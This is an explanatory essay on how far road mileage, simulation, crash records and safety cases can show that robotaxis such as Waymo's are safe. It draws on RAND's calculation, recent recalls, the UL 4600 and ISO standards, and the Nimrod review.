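In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to show that it is at least as safe as American drivers. The US death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the fleet would have to cover 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years. After a single death, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

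The table applies the formula to some real distances. The last column compares the highest plausible rate with the human death rate.

| Distance without a death | Highest plausible rate | Multiple of human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 miles, California's minimum for each test phase | 1 per 17,000 miles | 5,500 |
| 9 million miles, a year of testing by all companies in California | 1 per 3 million miles | 31 |
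| 100 million miles | 1 per 33 million miles | 2.8 |
| 275 million miles | 1 per 92 million miles | 1 |

The first distance comes from rules that California approved in April 2026, which Fredly (2026) describes in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. The second comes from the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). Road testing on this scale can reveal common faults, but it can't show that deaths will be rare.

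Waymo has driven much further. It had passed 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about 2 million a week. But the calculation strictly applies to one software version, and Waymo changes its software often. The release that introduced the school-bus fault was current for 11 weeks, so at that pace it drove at most 22 million miles. Even no deaths over that distance would not rule out a death rate more than 12 times that of human drivers. Counting miles from earlier versions means assuming that the new version is no worse, and the school-bus fault shows that this assumption can be wrong.

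The formula also assumes that events are independent. The 13 construction-zone incursions in Waymo's filing happened on only three days, because cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure. The number of different closures the fleet has met therefore matters more than its mileage, since driving a million miles past one unchanging set of roadworks would show little about how the cars would handle the next.

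Simulation can supply more variety. Engineers can replay a recorded bus encounter thousands of times with different timings, and 3,000 independent runs without a failure would put an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. This bound applies only to the encounters the simulator generates. If the simulated buses never behave in the way that caused the August release's error, more runs won't reveal it.

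### Recalls and the crash record

In late 2025 Waymo's own comparison with human drivers showed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians in the cities where it operates. NPR noted that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. By November 2026 Waymo claimed 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

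The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. The number of crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles had tripled the year before, but the company had also put more cars on the road. The falling rate suggests that the larger fleet has not become more dangerous per mile, but it doesn't by itself show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

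Injury crashes are common enough to measure in a fleet of this size, so the overall record is substantial evidence in Waymo's favour. The recalls don't contradict that record, because most of the recalled behaviour had not caused a crash. By early December 2025, Austin and Atlanta had reported 26 illegal passes of school buses. If each had carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring a child, the expected number of injuries would be 0.026. A risk that small would not show up in the crash statistics, but few parents would accept the behaviour continuing.

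Koopman, who led the drafting of a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, argues in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) that being safer than human drivers on average is not enough. A company should also avoid negligent driving and shifting risk onto vulnerable people such as pedestrians. On this view, a company with a low crash rate would still be at fault if its cars drove past a stopped school bus.

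### Safety cases and what they leave out

No feasible road test can establish that a robotaxi is safe, so engineers combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Koopman's standard, UL 4600, first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case should cover.

A safety case for school buses might start with the claim that the cars stay stopped until the bus has finished loading. That claim would depend on three others, each needing its own evidence: that the perception system recognises the lights and stop arm, that the driving policy keeps the car still, and that remote staff answer questions correctly. The August release made the second claim false, and the January incident contradicted the third.

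UL 4600 requires developers to justify their training and test data, including how well the data cover the operational design domain (ODD). It also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements taken in service that would show if a safety claim is false. One example would be the number of illegal passes per 10,000 school-bus encounters. Waymo's investigation of rising school-bus violations in October 2025 served a similar purpose, but only after cars had passed buses on public roads.

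ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards caused by a system's inadequate design or abilities when nothing has broken, as in the Cruise crash. It sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether developers know about them. Developers must reduce the risk in known unsafe scenarios, by changing the design or restricting the system's use, and search for unknown ones through analysis and varied testing. They must also keep monitoring the system after release. The standard covers machine learning mainly in an annex of guidance.

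Freeway construction was a known difficulty. When Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, its software engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, said that construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). The software interaction that made cars drive past school buses is a better candidate for an unknown unsafe scenario, because each part of the software could look reasonable on its own.

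Nobody can list the unknown scenarios, but a formula devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives a rough idea of how many surprises remain:

chance that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ total incidents

If a fleet has recorded 200 incidents and 40 kinds have occurred only once, about 20% of its next incidents will be of a kind it has not recorded before. This estimate assumes conditions stay the same, and it is too low if the fleet moves to freeways or to a rainier city.

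ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with machine learning in road vehicles. It asks developers to treat a dataset somewhat like a safety-critical component, with written requirements, a design, checks and maintenance. They have to consider whether the data are accurate, complete and representative of the conditions in which the vehicle will work, and keep the test data independent of the training data. After release, they have to watch for changes in those conditions and reassess the system when they retrain it. Zoox, for example, could specify how many kinds of smoke the data should include, at what densities and in what light, but only if someone first thought to include smoke.

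None of these documents sets a number of images or miles that makes a vehicle safe enough. That leaves room for new technology, but it also lets a developer choose the targets and write the argument for having met them. Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people asked to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. She proposed that they try to show it is unsafe instead. Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found this weakness in the safety case for a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and they missed serious fire hazards.

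US federal law doesn't require robotaxi companies to follow any of the three documents. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet NHTSA's standards, and the agency investigates defects after sale but does not approve vehicles beforehand. NHTSA aims to finish competency standards for autonomous vehicles before President Trump's current term ends, according to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*. California's new rules require companies to report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours for serious cases marked for priority review, and to answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.
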